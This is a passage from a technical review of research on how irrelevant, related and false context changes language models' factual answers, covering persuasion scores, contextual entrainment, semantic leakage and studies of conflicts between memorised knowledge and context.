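$$\Delta z_t = z_t(C+Q) - z_t(Q), \qquad \Delta_t = \log P(t \mid C+Q) - \log P(t \mid Q)$$

The change in a token's logit, $\Delta z_t$, can differ from the change in its log-probability, $\Delta_t$. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so $\Delta_t$ equals $\Delta z_t$ minus the change in the logarithm of that sum. If every logit fell by one point, each $\Delta z_t$ would be −1 and no probability would change. A drop in the right answer's logit is therefore evidence about the model's computation, but it doesn't by itself show that the answer became less likely.

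Du and colleagues wanted a measure that takes in all possible answers. Their persuasion score compares the full distributions with and without the context:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is zero when the context changes nothing and grows as probability moves to answers that used to be unlikely. The susceptibility score averages it over contexts, to show how easily a given query can be swayed:

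$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

If $p(a \mid q)$ is the average over those contexts, $\chi$ equals the mutual information between context and answer. Du and colleagues estimated $\chi$ from 600 constructed contexts for each relation, so the estimate depends on which contexts they chose.

Neither score shows which answer the context favours. A context that makes a model more confident in "French" can have the same persuasion score as one that moves it towards "Japanese". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a target answer. In its simplest form, the paper's targeted persuasion score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

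An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. It pairs one query about a film's original language with three contexts, A, B and C. "Japanese" ranks eleventh when the query has no context. "Other tokens" covers the rest of the vocabulary, and those tokens keep the same proportions relative to one another.

| Invented figures | Query alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
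| P("French") | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| P("English") | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| P("Japanese") | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| P(other tokens) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Class in the four-way count | | Context-dominant | Query-dominant | No influence |
| First answer changed? | | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log-probability shift of "French" | | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.88 |
| Logit gap, "Japanese" minus "French" | −4.09 | +0.18 | −0.05 | −3.22 |
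| Persuasion score (nats) | | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Targeted score for "Japanese" | | +0.35 | +0.39 | 0.00 |

Context B has the highest persuasion score and raises "Japanese" the most, but the case is query-dominant because "French" still leads by two points. Context C lowers "French" the most and changes the answer, but the four-way count records no influence. The logit gap also moves towards "Japanese" under C, even though "Japanese" gains nothing, because "French" has fallen relative to "English". A memorisation ratio with "French" as the original answer and "Japanese" as the substitute would be one half, because it would count A and B and exclude C.

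Real models show the same kind of disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba trained as an assistant, 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Contexts that changed the top answer to the false one generally had higher targeted scores, but some contexts scored high without changing it. Du and colleagues compared persuasion scores with the answers of Pythia 6.9B on 122 topics. For 59% of the topics, contexts whose answer the model adopted on open questions scored significantly higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. On yes-or-no questions, this held for only 34% of the topics, which surprised the researchers.

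They also compared susceptibility with the memorisation ratio for individual subjects. Susceptibility was low for subjects where the model nearly always kept its original answer, but could be high or low where it often gave that answer up. They suggest this depends on how confident the model was to begin with.

The choice of measure may matter less for broad comparisons. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, scores each answer given with irrelevant context as 1 if it matches the answer given without context and 0 otherwise. The average score is one minus the answer change rate, so Llama's 38.3% would correspond to 0.617. A second score, computed from changes in probability, supported the same trends across models and methods. Counting changed answers can therefore be adequate for ranking models, even though it can misdescribe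 individual prompts.

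## Experiments with context that says nothing about the fact

The counts in *Stochastic Chameleons* record which tokens reach the top three. Niu and colleagues instead measured how the scores of particular tokens change, including tokens far too improbable to appear in any top ten. They used 15 of the 47 relations in LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts. They dropped the other relations because the facts were either too obscure for the models (superheroes' arch-enemies, for example) or about linguistic patterns or biases.

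One of Niu and colleagues' queries is "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with the correct answer "orange". The related context is a true fact from the same relation, "On the inside, bananas are white." The irrelevant context comes from a relation with different kinds of subject and answer, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." The random context is a single word picked at random, such as "Promotion". For each context, they compared the logits of "orange" and of the context word ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion") with and without the context. The table gives the average changes for five models.

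| Model | Context word: related | Irrelevant | Random | Correct answer: related | Irrelevant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.08 | +4.92 | +4.01 | +0.75 | −1.23 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.43 | +4.58 | +4.33 | +1.88 | +0.11 | −0.95 |
| Llama-2-13B | +3.63 | +3.84 | +3.91 | +0.84 | −0.72 | −1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | +4.10 | +3.05 | +1.89 | +1.19 | −1.06 | −2.18 |
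| GPT-2 XL | +3.23 | +4.59 | +1.44 | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

The context word's score rose in every model under every kind of context. This effect, called contextual entrainment, occurs even when the word is unrelated to the query. It differs from induction, a better-known kind of copying in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier. A related context could trigger induction, because it often shares a phrase such as "in the city of" with the query. But the score also rises for a single random word, which shares no such phrase with the query.

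Niu and colleagues say the effect applies to any token in the context. But in full sentences they tracked only the word in the answer's position ("Ottawa", but not "capital" or "Canada"), so the evidence for the broader claim comes mainly from the random words.

With irrelevant and random contexts, the average probability of the context word rose by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, but from a very low start. In Llama-3.1-8B, words like "Ottawa" went from 0.008% to 0.25%, while the correct answer still had 35%. Entrainment alone would rarely make such a word the most likely answer. The probability of words from related contexts rose only about sixfold but reached 3%, because the query alone already made them somewhat likely.

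### False statements about another subject

In a fourth condition, Niu and colleagues replaced the answer in a related fact with a wrong one. For example, before a query about Greece's continent, the prompt included "Japan is in Africa" instead of "Japan is in Asia". The false statements consistently had a larger effect than the true ones. "Africa" gained more from the false sentence than "Asia" did from the true one, and it also ended with a higher logit.

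As with the bananas and mangoes, the false sentence does not contradict the queried fact, so the answer "Africa" does not show that the prompt's claim has overridden the model's memory. Both the true and false versions contain one continent in the same position, so the presence of the word can't explain the difference between them. Niu and colleagues conclude that meaning affects the strength of entrainment, and they warn that models may be especially vulnerable to misinformation. The result shows that a false sentence can disturb answers about other subjects, but it doesn't explain why falsehood matters.

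### What happens to the correct answer

In the Germany example from Kukreja and colleagues, related context raised the logit of "Berlin", irrelevant sentences lowered it, and a random word barely changed it. In the averages from Niu and colleagues, related context also tends to help and irrelevant context to harm, but in Llama-3.1-8B a random word hurt the correct answer almost as much as an irrelevant sentence did.

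The averages also hide large differences between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, related context raised the average probability of the correct answer from 19% to 51% for countries' currencies, but lowered it from 36% to 28% for the continents of landmarks. Even irrelevant context sometimes helped. For the languages of countries, it raised the average probability from 23% to 56%, as much as related context did. A random word lowered it to 18%, so a complete factual sentence may have helped the model interpret "language" literally. Niu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the related contexts that improved the Argentina query.

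Kukreja and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant context in five base models. They used short facts from other relations and encyclopaedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens, excluding any that mentioned the subject, the answer or close relatives of the answer. They recorded the correct answer's logit and its lead over the strongest competitor.

| Model | Short fact: logit | Short fact: lead | Paragraph: logit | Paragraph: lead |
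|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The correct answer's logit can fall much more than its lead over competing answers. A short irrelevant fact lowered the correct logit in Llama by 1.45, close to the 1.23 that Niu and colleagues found, but reduced the lead by only 0.28. The competitors' logits must have fallen by most of the 1.45 too, so the drop in the correct logit overstates how close the correct answer came to losing its lead. Paragraphs reduced the lead much more. Qwen was an exception, since short irrelevant facts slightly helped it.

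When Kukreja and colleagues varied the length of the irrelevant context from 1 to 300 tokens, the loss levelled off at about 50 tokens. They found similar losses when they put the irrelevant text after the query or in the middle of it, so the text doesn't have to come first to do harm.

Entrainment cannot fully explain these losses, because the score of "Computers" can rise without changing the logit of "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues attribute the fall in that logit mainly to weaker contributions from the query's words in certain attention heads.

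### From single words to whole sentences

Models usually write more than one word. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a whole sentence becomes more likely after it has appeared in the context. They put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and calculated how probable it was that the model would reply with the sentence about Paris. For a sentence $s$ with $n$ tokens, they define entrainment as

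$$E(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(s_i \mid C+Q, s_{<i}) - \log P(s_i \mid Q, s_{<i})\Big]$$

where $C$ is the sentence $s$ itself, $Q$ is the query, and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the reply so far. Dividing by $n$ makes long and short sentences comparable.

The full study covers 26 models from seven families. In the six that Liu and Chu examined most closely (the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the average over 16 LRE relations was +2.02. By the geometric mean, a token became about 7.5 times as probable. A six-token sentence would therefore become about 180,000 times as probable, though its initial probability must have been tiny.

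Liu and Chu derive the sentence effect from the word effect, arguing that if every word in the context becomes more probable, the sum over the words of a sentence must rise too. But once the model has produced "Paris is part of", it has repeated the beginning of a sentence it has already read, so induction predicts "France". The sentence measure therefore combines entrainment with ordinary sequence copying, two effects that Niu and colleagues deliberately separated.

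When the models answered freely, related context lowered the base models' accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 67.4% to 54.4% in Mistral-7B and from 57.0% to 7.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The assistant versions lost much less or nothing. This seems to conflict with the finding that related context raises the correct answer's logit, but the form of the prompt may explain the difference. The queries of Niu and colleagues stop just where the answer belongs, and a related fact shows what kind of word comes next. Liu and Chu's prompts end with a question mark, so a base model can continue with something other than an answer, such as another statement like the one it has just read.

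They also tested opinions, using questions from the World Values Survey. A prompt might contain a view about immigrant neighbours and then ask how important family is. They sorted each reply by whether it was closer to a supporting or an opposing statement on the question. Replies that leaned towards opposition without context stayed on that side only 54.9% of the time after an unrelated supportive opinion. But the figure was only 79.1% when the context was the model's own earlier reply, so the unrelated opinion probably doesn't account for all the changes. Sorting the replies by comparing numerical representations of the texts may also have added errors.

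### Words that are present and words that are absent

Contextual entrainment and class-based (mis)generalisation make different predictions. Entrainment makes words in the context more probable, whatever the query asks for. This explains why "Promotion" becomes more probable when it appears before a question about the colour of mangoes. Class-based generalisation cannot explain that, since "Promotion" is not a colour. Of the two, only class-based generalisation can explain "Japanese" after the Honda sentence, because the word is not in the context.

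One prompt from Niu and colleagues shows both effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and asked for the capital of Nigeria. The first token of "Abuja" still ranked first, with "Berlin" second, only 0.86 logits behind, and "Moscow" fourth. Entrainment can help explain "Moscow", but "Berlin" isn't in the prompt. The model must have associated it with Germany, and it fits a query about capitals.

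Some results require both explanations. When the context contains "French" and the answer should be a language, "French" gains from being repeated and also has support from the query because it is a language. In Llama-3.1-8B, words from related contexts rose by about 4 logits on average and words from irrelevant contexts by about 5, but the related words started almost 6 logits higher and so finished well ahead. Entrainment raised the words by similar amounts in both conditions, and how close a word came to the top depended largely on how well it fit the query. This may be why Cheng and colleagues saw so much copying when the context contained a word of the right class.

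*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that in the Cerebras-GPT family, as models grow, entrainment weakens for related contexts and strengthens for irrelevant and random ones.

### Semantic leakage

"Japanese" is an isolated example, but similar associations are also common outside factual recall. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage: a word's associations influence the output more than they should. In other examples, a prompt that mentioned koalas led to eucalyptus leaves as a favourite food, and one that used "cold feet" to mean nervousness led to an injured ankle.

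To measure leakage, they wrote 109 prompts by hand and paired each with a control, such as "He works as a", that lacked the suggestive word. A pair scores 1 if the model's output from the full prompt is closer in meaning to that word, 0 if the control's output is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score, and a model without leakage should score 50%. A rate of 75% could mean that half the pairs leak every time and chance decides the rest.

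Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT and Llama families, sampling ten outputs per prompt at each of four levels of randomness where possible. All 13 leaked, at rates from 61% to 86% across three automatic ways of comparing meanings. Human judges, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, put the rate for Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic rates of 71% to 77%. GPT-4o also leaked in Chinese and Hebrew, and with prompts that began in one of those languages and ended in English. Human judges put its rates in those tests between 71% and 78%, so leakage doesn't require the output to repeat a string of letters from the prompt.

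Nothing the model learned in training determines the answers to these prompts, such as what the man who likes yellow does for a living, so even a weak association can influence them. "A Secret" does have a definite original language, and leak rates can't predict how often an association will override it. Gonen and colleagues also chose prompts they expected to leak, and their score counts repetition as well as association. For example, when a prompt said that John likes tigers, one model answered that his father worked "as a tiger in a zoo".

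Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether such outputs are mistakes. A person who reads "He likes yellow" may assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason, and a continuation about a school bus connects the two sentences. That defence is weaker for the Honda prompt, because the film's language is a matter of fact.

### A theory of recall by association

*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical account of how associated words could redirect recall. It starts from prompts that mislead a model without stating anything false. GPT-2 correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but after "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" it answered "Chicago". Llama-2-7B gave the same answer only when the sentence was repeated several times.

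Jiang and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts that each come with a false alternative. The sentence "Do not think of Guam" gives no information about where the Eiffel Tower is. Yet putting such sentences before the queries markedly increased the share for which the false alternative was more probable than the truth, and repeating them up to five times increased it further. Words merely related to the false answer, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", could also have this effect. They infer that the models do more than copy. They suggest that the words of a prompt act as clues and that a model retrieves whatever the clues jointly indicate, largely regardless of what the sentence means.

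Their theory studies this idea in an artificial task. Every token is a string of $m$ binary digits, and each digit represents a hidden feature, such as being a capital or being French. There are $2^m$ tokens, one for each combination. For each puzzle they pick an answer $z^*$ at random and then draw the context tokens with probability

$$p(z \mid z^*) \propto e^{-D_H(z, z^*)/\beta}, \qquad z \neq z^*$$

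where $D_H$ is the number of digits in which two tokens differ, and a smaller $\beta$ favours closer matches. The context thus consists of tokens that resemble the answer but never includes the answer itself. The model has to work out which token they resemble.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single attention layer can do this with as few errors as desired, provided that $m$ is at least 3 and the context is long enough. In their construction, attention gives all context tokens equal weight, and the token vectors are perpendicular to one another. A matrix of weights then links each possible answer to its neighbours, the tokens that differ from it in one digit. Multiplying this out gives a simple score for each possible answer $t$, where $L$ is the length of the context:

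$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{\text{number of context tokens that differ from } t \text{ in one digit}}{L}$$

The model in effect counts votes, so the condition on $m$ makes sense. With only two digits, 00 and 11 have the same neighbours and would always tie.

In an invented example, $m$ is 3 and the context is 001, 010, 100. All three tokens are neighbours of 000, which wins with a score of 1. Adding 110, 101, 011 and a second 110, all neighbours of 111, lowers the score of 000 to 3/7, and 111 wins with 4/7 although it appears nowhere in the context. "Japanese" could overtake "French" in the same way, through votes from words associated with Japan. Vote counting would thus provide a mechanism for the simpler alternative to class-based generalisation, in which the query and the context each add their own support.

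The theorem concerns correct recall. Jiang and colleagues infer the claim about misleading context from it, and they support that claim with experiments in which mixed contexts caused trained toy models to fail. They say that it partially explains the behaviour of real models. They could also replace the corresponding weights in trained toy models with the constructed ones without losing much accuracy, so training seems to reach a similar solution.

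The toy transformer is much simpler than a real language model. It has one layer, no residual stream and no feed-forward block, and it ignores word order, so it could not distinguish a query from its context. The theorem also assumes that every context token is informative. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on a version where only tokens sharing the answer's first digit were informative, the models learned to give those tokens more attention. Larger models might likewise learn to give an irrelevant sentence less weight, which a model that weights all tokens equally cannot do.

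The construction also leaves out contextual entrainment. A token raises the scores of tokens associated with it but never its own, so mentioning "Chicago" would not raise the score of "Chicago". The theorem therefore fits "Japanese" after Honda better than it fits "Chicago" after the denial, which is the example Jiang and colleagues use to introduce it.

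## Experiments with context that asserts a false answer

The answer "French" is consistent with the Honda sentence. Yu and colleagues used prompts whose context contradicts the memorised answer, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which made 62,992 prompts. They let each model write a full sentence and checked which of the two cities it contained. Pythia-1.4b gave the false capital in 26% of cases and the memorised one in 43%.

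*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) objects that benchmarks of such conflicts score one answer per question and never vary the context alone, which is necessary to separate a model's knowledge from what it reads in the context. The capitals experiment does vary the context alone, keeping the same question about Poland while changing the false capital nearly 250 times.

### Well-known countries and well-known cities

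Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each name occurs in its 210 million documents. The more often the queried country appeared there, the more often the model answered with the real capital. Models were also more likely to repeat the false capital given in the context when it was an obscure one, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than when it was Beijing. The pattern held across the Pythia and GPT-2 models, especially the larger ones.

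Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for the false answer. When they put people of varying fame into the passages, their T5 model adopted famous names more often than obscure ones, at least on questions whose answers had appeared in its training. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results. For example, T5 had extra training in answering questions from passages, and a city like Beijing is strongly associated with another country. Neither study tests these explanations.

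Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment in 2026 on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Ministral-3 (Mistral) families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five relations (athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages). Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, though the families differed widely.

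The training texts of the newer models are not public, so each country's frequency was estimated from a general word list. A model counted as following the earlier pattern if it passed two tests. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and its rate of memorised answers had to reach 0.3, and that rate had to be at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models passed both. The table shows how often some of the models gave the memorised capital.

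| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 18.2% | 80.2% | 0.51 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

Some of the exceptions are less clear than they look. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital so rarely that a frequency effect could hardly have shown up. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B failed the correlation test, but its rarest tenth of countries still stands out, since every other tenth scored about 80% or more. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better counterexample, because its rate of memorised answers could have varied widely but stayed between 21% and 32% in every tenth.

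Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, against Pythia's 300 billion, so it may have learned even rare capitals thoroughly. But the Qwen3 base models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on the same amount and do show the effect, so volume alone can't be the reason. The second is that the word list may not reflect the models' training data well. *MemoReason* (2026) used actual training counts for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and found no clear link between how often a document's names appeared in training and how much accuracy fell when invented names replaced them. It tested reasoning about documents, so its result is only indirect evidence about capitals, but it suggests that better counts wouldn't necessarily make the effect reappear.

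### Checking that the model knew the fact

A low rate of memorised answers is hard to interpret unless the model can answer the same questions without the false statement. The smaller models could not do this for book authors. Averaged over the 31 models, the memorised answer appeared in 7% of the founder prompts, 18% of the author prompts and 58% of the official-language prompts, and part of that gap reflects missing knowledge. Du and colleagues raise the same problem with the memorisation ratio, which doesn't distinguish between models that had memorised the answer but followed the context and models that had never memorised it.

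The problem also affects the 2021 results. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which doesn't show that the model could answer without it. In one comparison, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. This difference may have little to do with how much the model relied on the passage when it could also answer from memory.

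A baseline without context can miss facts that a model stores but fails to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures storage and recall separately. In 10 of 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall of stored facts than in storage. Fouilhé and colleagues looked for stored facts that models fail to produce by comparing the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one, with no false statement in the prompt. For every relation, every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least half the time. Guessing would also be right half the time, so only scores well above half show that a model has stored something.

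### Passages, filler and wording

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim, false answers became more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B's rate of false answers rose from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 medium's, already 94%, rose by only one point.

Fluency may not be the only reason, because such a passage is also longer and may name the false answer more than once. Adding only a second copy of the bare sentence brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% false answers.

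To test the effect of length, they kept the single false sentence and put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between it and the question. Pythia-2.8B then preferred the false capital on 93% of prompts, compared with 29% without the filler, although the added prose contained nothing about Poland or London. The effect varied across other model families. The same filler lowered the share of false answers by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 22.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter version trained for reasoning. The fluent passage shifted answers in the same direction in every model, so it must do more than add length.

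The position of the filler also matters. When the filler came before the false sentence instead of after it, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital on only 40.7% of prompts. This is puzzling, because the false sentence is then right next to the question, where one might expect it to have the most influence.

Changing the wording of the question had the largest effect. Each prompt kept the same false sentence but followed it with different text, such as "Poland's capital is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is". With the original question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital. It did so on 71% of prompts with "The capital of Poland is" and on 95% with the "Of course" version. This 95-point difference is the largest that Fouilhé and colleagues report, although the figure in their abstract is "up to 80". Across the five wordings, this rate varied by 7 to 16 points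 in GPT-2 models and by 23 to 90 points in Pythia models, with the smallest Pythia model varying least and the largest most.

Qwen3-14B had therefore stored most of the capitals, but the question form kept it from producing them and may also have hidden an effect of frequency. Fouilhé and colleagues don't know which features of the wording are responsible. One possibility is that "Q:" and "A:" resemble a reading exercise, where the answer should come from the text above, whereas "Of course" introduces something everyone knows.

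They also tried denying the false answer, with "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-12B preferred the false answer on 51% of prompts after the assertion and 9% after the denial, so the "not" affected its answers. Pythia-160M preferred it on 96% of prompts after the assertion and 97% after the denial. Even Pythia-2.8B preferred the denied city 64% of the time when the plant-cell prose followed the denial. A model that gives the same answer whether the prompt asserts or denies it is not relying on the prompt's claim, so contextual entrainment seems a better explanation than reliance on the context's claim.

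### Stubborn models and deferential models

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the same models could keep their original answers or adopt false ones, depending on how the false evidence was made. They first asked eight models questions without any evidence and had them write a passage supporting each answer. They discarded answers that a model didn't repeat when shown its own passage, then made false evidence in two ways.

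Swapping names in the supporting passage produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", which still contain clues to the original answer. The models often kept their own answer, even though the prompt told them to use the evidence. But when ChatGPT wrote a coherent false passage from scratch, the models mostly adopted the false answer. With two such passages, the memorisation ratio on one question set ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. Both conditions used the same models and questions, so this is better evidence that coherence matters than any comparison between studies. Longpre and colleagues had also found signs of this effect. On questions similar to those it was trained on, T5 went back to the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or place replaced a date or number.

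Xie and colleagues next showed each model its own supporting passage together with one false passage. The memorisation ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, which they attribute to confirmation bias. But a model choosing at random between the passages would score 50%, so ChatGPT's figure doesn't show a preference for its own answer. The evidence for such a preference is stronger for GPT-4, which reached 80% on the most popular subjects. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B scored 33% when its own passage came first and 83% when the false one did.

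Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that findings like these only seem to contradict one another, because researchers have been comparing three different situations:

- In Regime 1, the model sees a single document and nothing else calls up its own answer. The quality of the document mainly determines the outcome.
- In Regime 2, the model's answer and a conflicting document are both explicitly present, for instance because the model has already answered. How well it knows the fact matters most.
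- In Regime 3, the task tells the model which source to use, and this decides the outcome.

On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both studied Regime 1, but with evidence of different quality. Showing a model passages for both answers belongs to Regime 2. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on one question set for a model trained to read many passages at once. Jeripity Venkata explains the low ratios by saying that a large amount of agreeing evidence overwhelms the model's memory and turns Regime 2 back into Regime 1.

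The paper's opening contrast between the 2021 and 2023 studies is too simple. It reports that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in the first and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second. But the 2021 rates varied widely with T5's training, and the 96% figure fits ChatGPT better than some of the other models that Xie and colleagues tested.

### Testing the three regimes

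Jeripity Venkata tested the proposal on five assistant models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. In the simplest condition, one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", came before the question. In Regime 2, the model first answered the question and then received the false sentence in a second message. In Regime 3, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer essentially every time. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer in the other conditions.

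| Model | One false sentence | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5 of 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41 of 100 |

The counts in the last column are recomputed from the results for obscure, middling and popular subjects. The published overall rates are higher (for example, 11.8% for Gemini and 70.8% for DeepSeek) and match the counts only if the rates exclude replies that gave neither answer. That would exclude 49 of Gemini's 100 replies, so its 6 false answers don't mean it gave the memorised answer 94 times.

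In Regime 2, models did seem less likely to switch to the false answer when they could recall the fact well. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek showed drops of similar size, and Gemini almost none. However, the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly to begin with, and the main analysis doesn't control for this. Popularity may therefore partly reflect whether a model could recall the fact at all, which is the same baseline problem as before.

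The comparison between the first two conditions is also confounded. The second message began with "New source disagrees", a warning that the single-sentence prompt lacked, so some of the added resistance could come from those words rather than from the model's earlier answer.

The 31-model replication poses a more basic difficulty. Its prompts, like the original ones about Poland, belong to Regime 1, where familiarity with the fact should make little difference. Yet Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised answer 18% of the time for the rarest countries and 80% for the most common, and 17 models showed a clear effect of frequency. Familiarity also mattered for Llama 4 Maverick in Jeripity Venkata's own data, where the model adopted 94.7% of false answers about obscure subjects but 72.0% about popular ones. The other four models followed the false sentence almost every time, so there was little room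 for a difference to appear.

The regimes also don't predict the effects of filler or wording. Filler text about plant cells adds no evidence, earlier answer or instruction, but it shifted the results for Pythia and Ministral-3 in opposite directions by dozens of points. The phrase "of course" doesn't name a source to trust, but it still moved Qwen3-14B from one extreme to the other. Regime 3 could perhaps cover these effects if any hint about the expected kind of answer counts as a task, but researchers would then have to identify the hint before the experiment for the theory to predict anything.

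The boundaries are also uncertain. Xie and colleagues told models to answer from the evidence, which seems to place their single-document test in Regime 3 rather than Regime 1. The plausibility of the document also still matters when the task is explicit. *Task Matters* instructed GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible false claim, and 33.7% when the false claim was plausible. Those prompts used whole passages and multiple-choice answers, which may be why the instruction protected GPT-5.2 less than it protected GPT-5.5 against a single sentence.

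Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. The evidence favours their view, because the same model, fact and false sentence can give nearly opposite results under two wordings. The regimes may still describe ordinary chat use better than text completion, since the two papers tested different kinds of prompt and the replication fed raw text even to models trained as assistants. The regimes are also useful as a list of conditions to match before comparing studies. But they leave out some of the largest effects measured so far on whether a model answers from memory or context.

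### What carries over to irrelevant context

The baseline check applies unchanged to cases like the Honda prompt. The finding that context is less likely to override well-known facts probably applies too, since the three models that Cheng and colleagues tested changed right answers much less often than wrong ones. The denial experiment also bears on irrelevant context, because it shows that mentioning a word can make a model more likely to answer with it, even when the prompt gives no reason to believe it is correct.

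Results about persuasiveness don't transfer as easily. Making the Honda sentence more coherent would not make it better evidence that the film is in Japanese. An instruction to rely only on the document would leave the model with no answer, but an instruction to use its own knowledge could in principle still help.

The effect of wording is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues found that rewording made little difference, but they tested only plain fragments. The large differences appeared between fragments, questions and openings such as "Of course". A rate measured on fragments may therefore not hold for questions, which most people use to ask a model for a fact.

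Xie and colleagues tested irrelevant evidence with multiple-choice questions. They gave the models retrieved passages unrelated to the subject of the question, and accepted "uncertain" as a reply when no passage supported an answer. With one such passage, ChatGPT kept its original answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama2-7B kept its answer 6.3% of the time and gave an irrelevant one 92.4% of the time. When the prompt also contained one passage supporting the original answer and one contradicting it, irrelevant answers fell to 0.9% for ChatGPT and 2.6% for Llama2-7B. The unrelated passage was thus most harmful when nothing else in the prompt addressed the question, as in the Honda example.

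## Following the two answers through the layers

A model's output shows that "Japanese" scored higher than "French", but not where inside the model it took the lead. To find out, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,000 context-dominant and 1,000 query-dominant prompts. All came from the mixed groups of the four-way count, so the findings don't cover prompts where the context eliminated every query-based candidate.

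Researchers used three methods to follow the two answers through the layers. The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from each layer without changing the computation. Activation patching corrupts part of the input, then restores the original activation at a single point. Attention knockout stops the model from attending to chosen tokens. Because patching and knockout alter the computation, they can test whether a part of it affects the answer, whereas the logit lens can only show that an answer is readable at a given layer.

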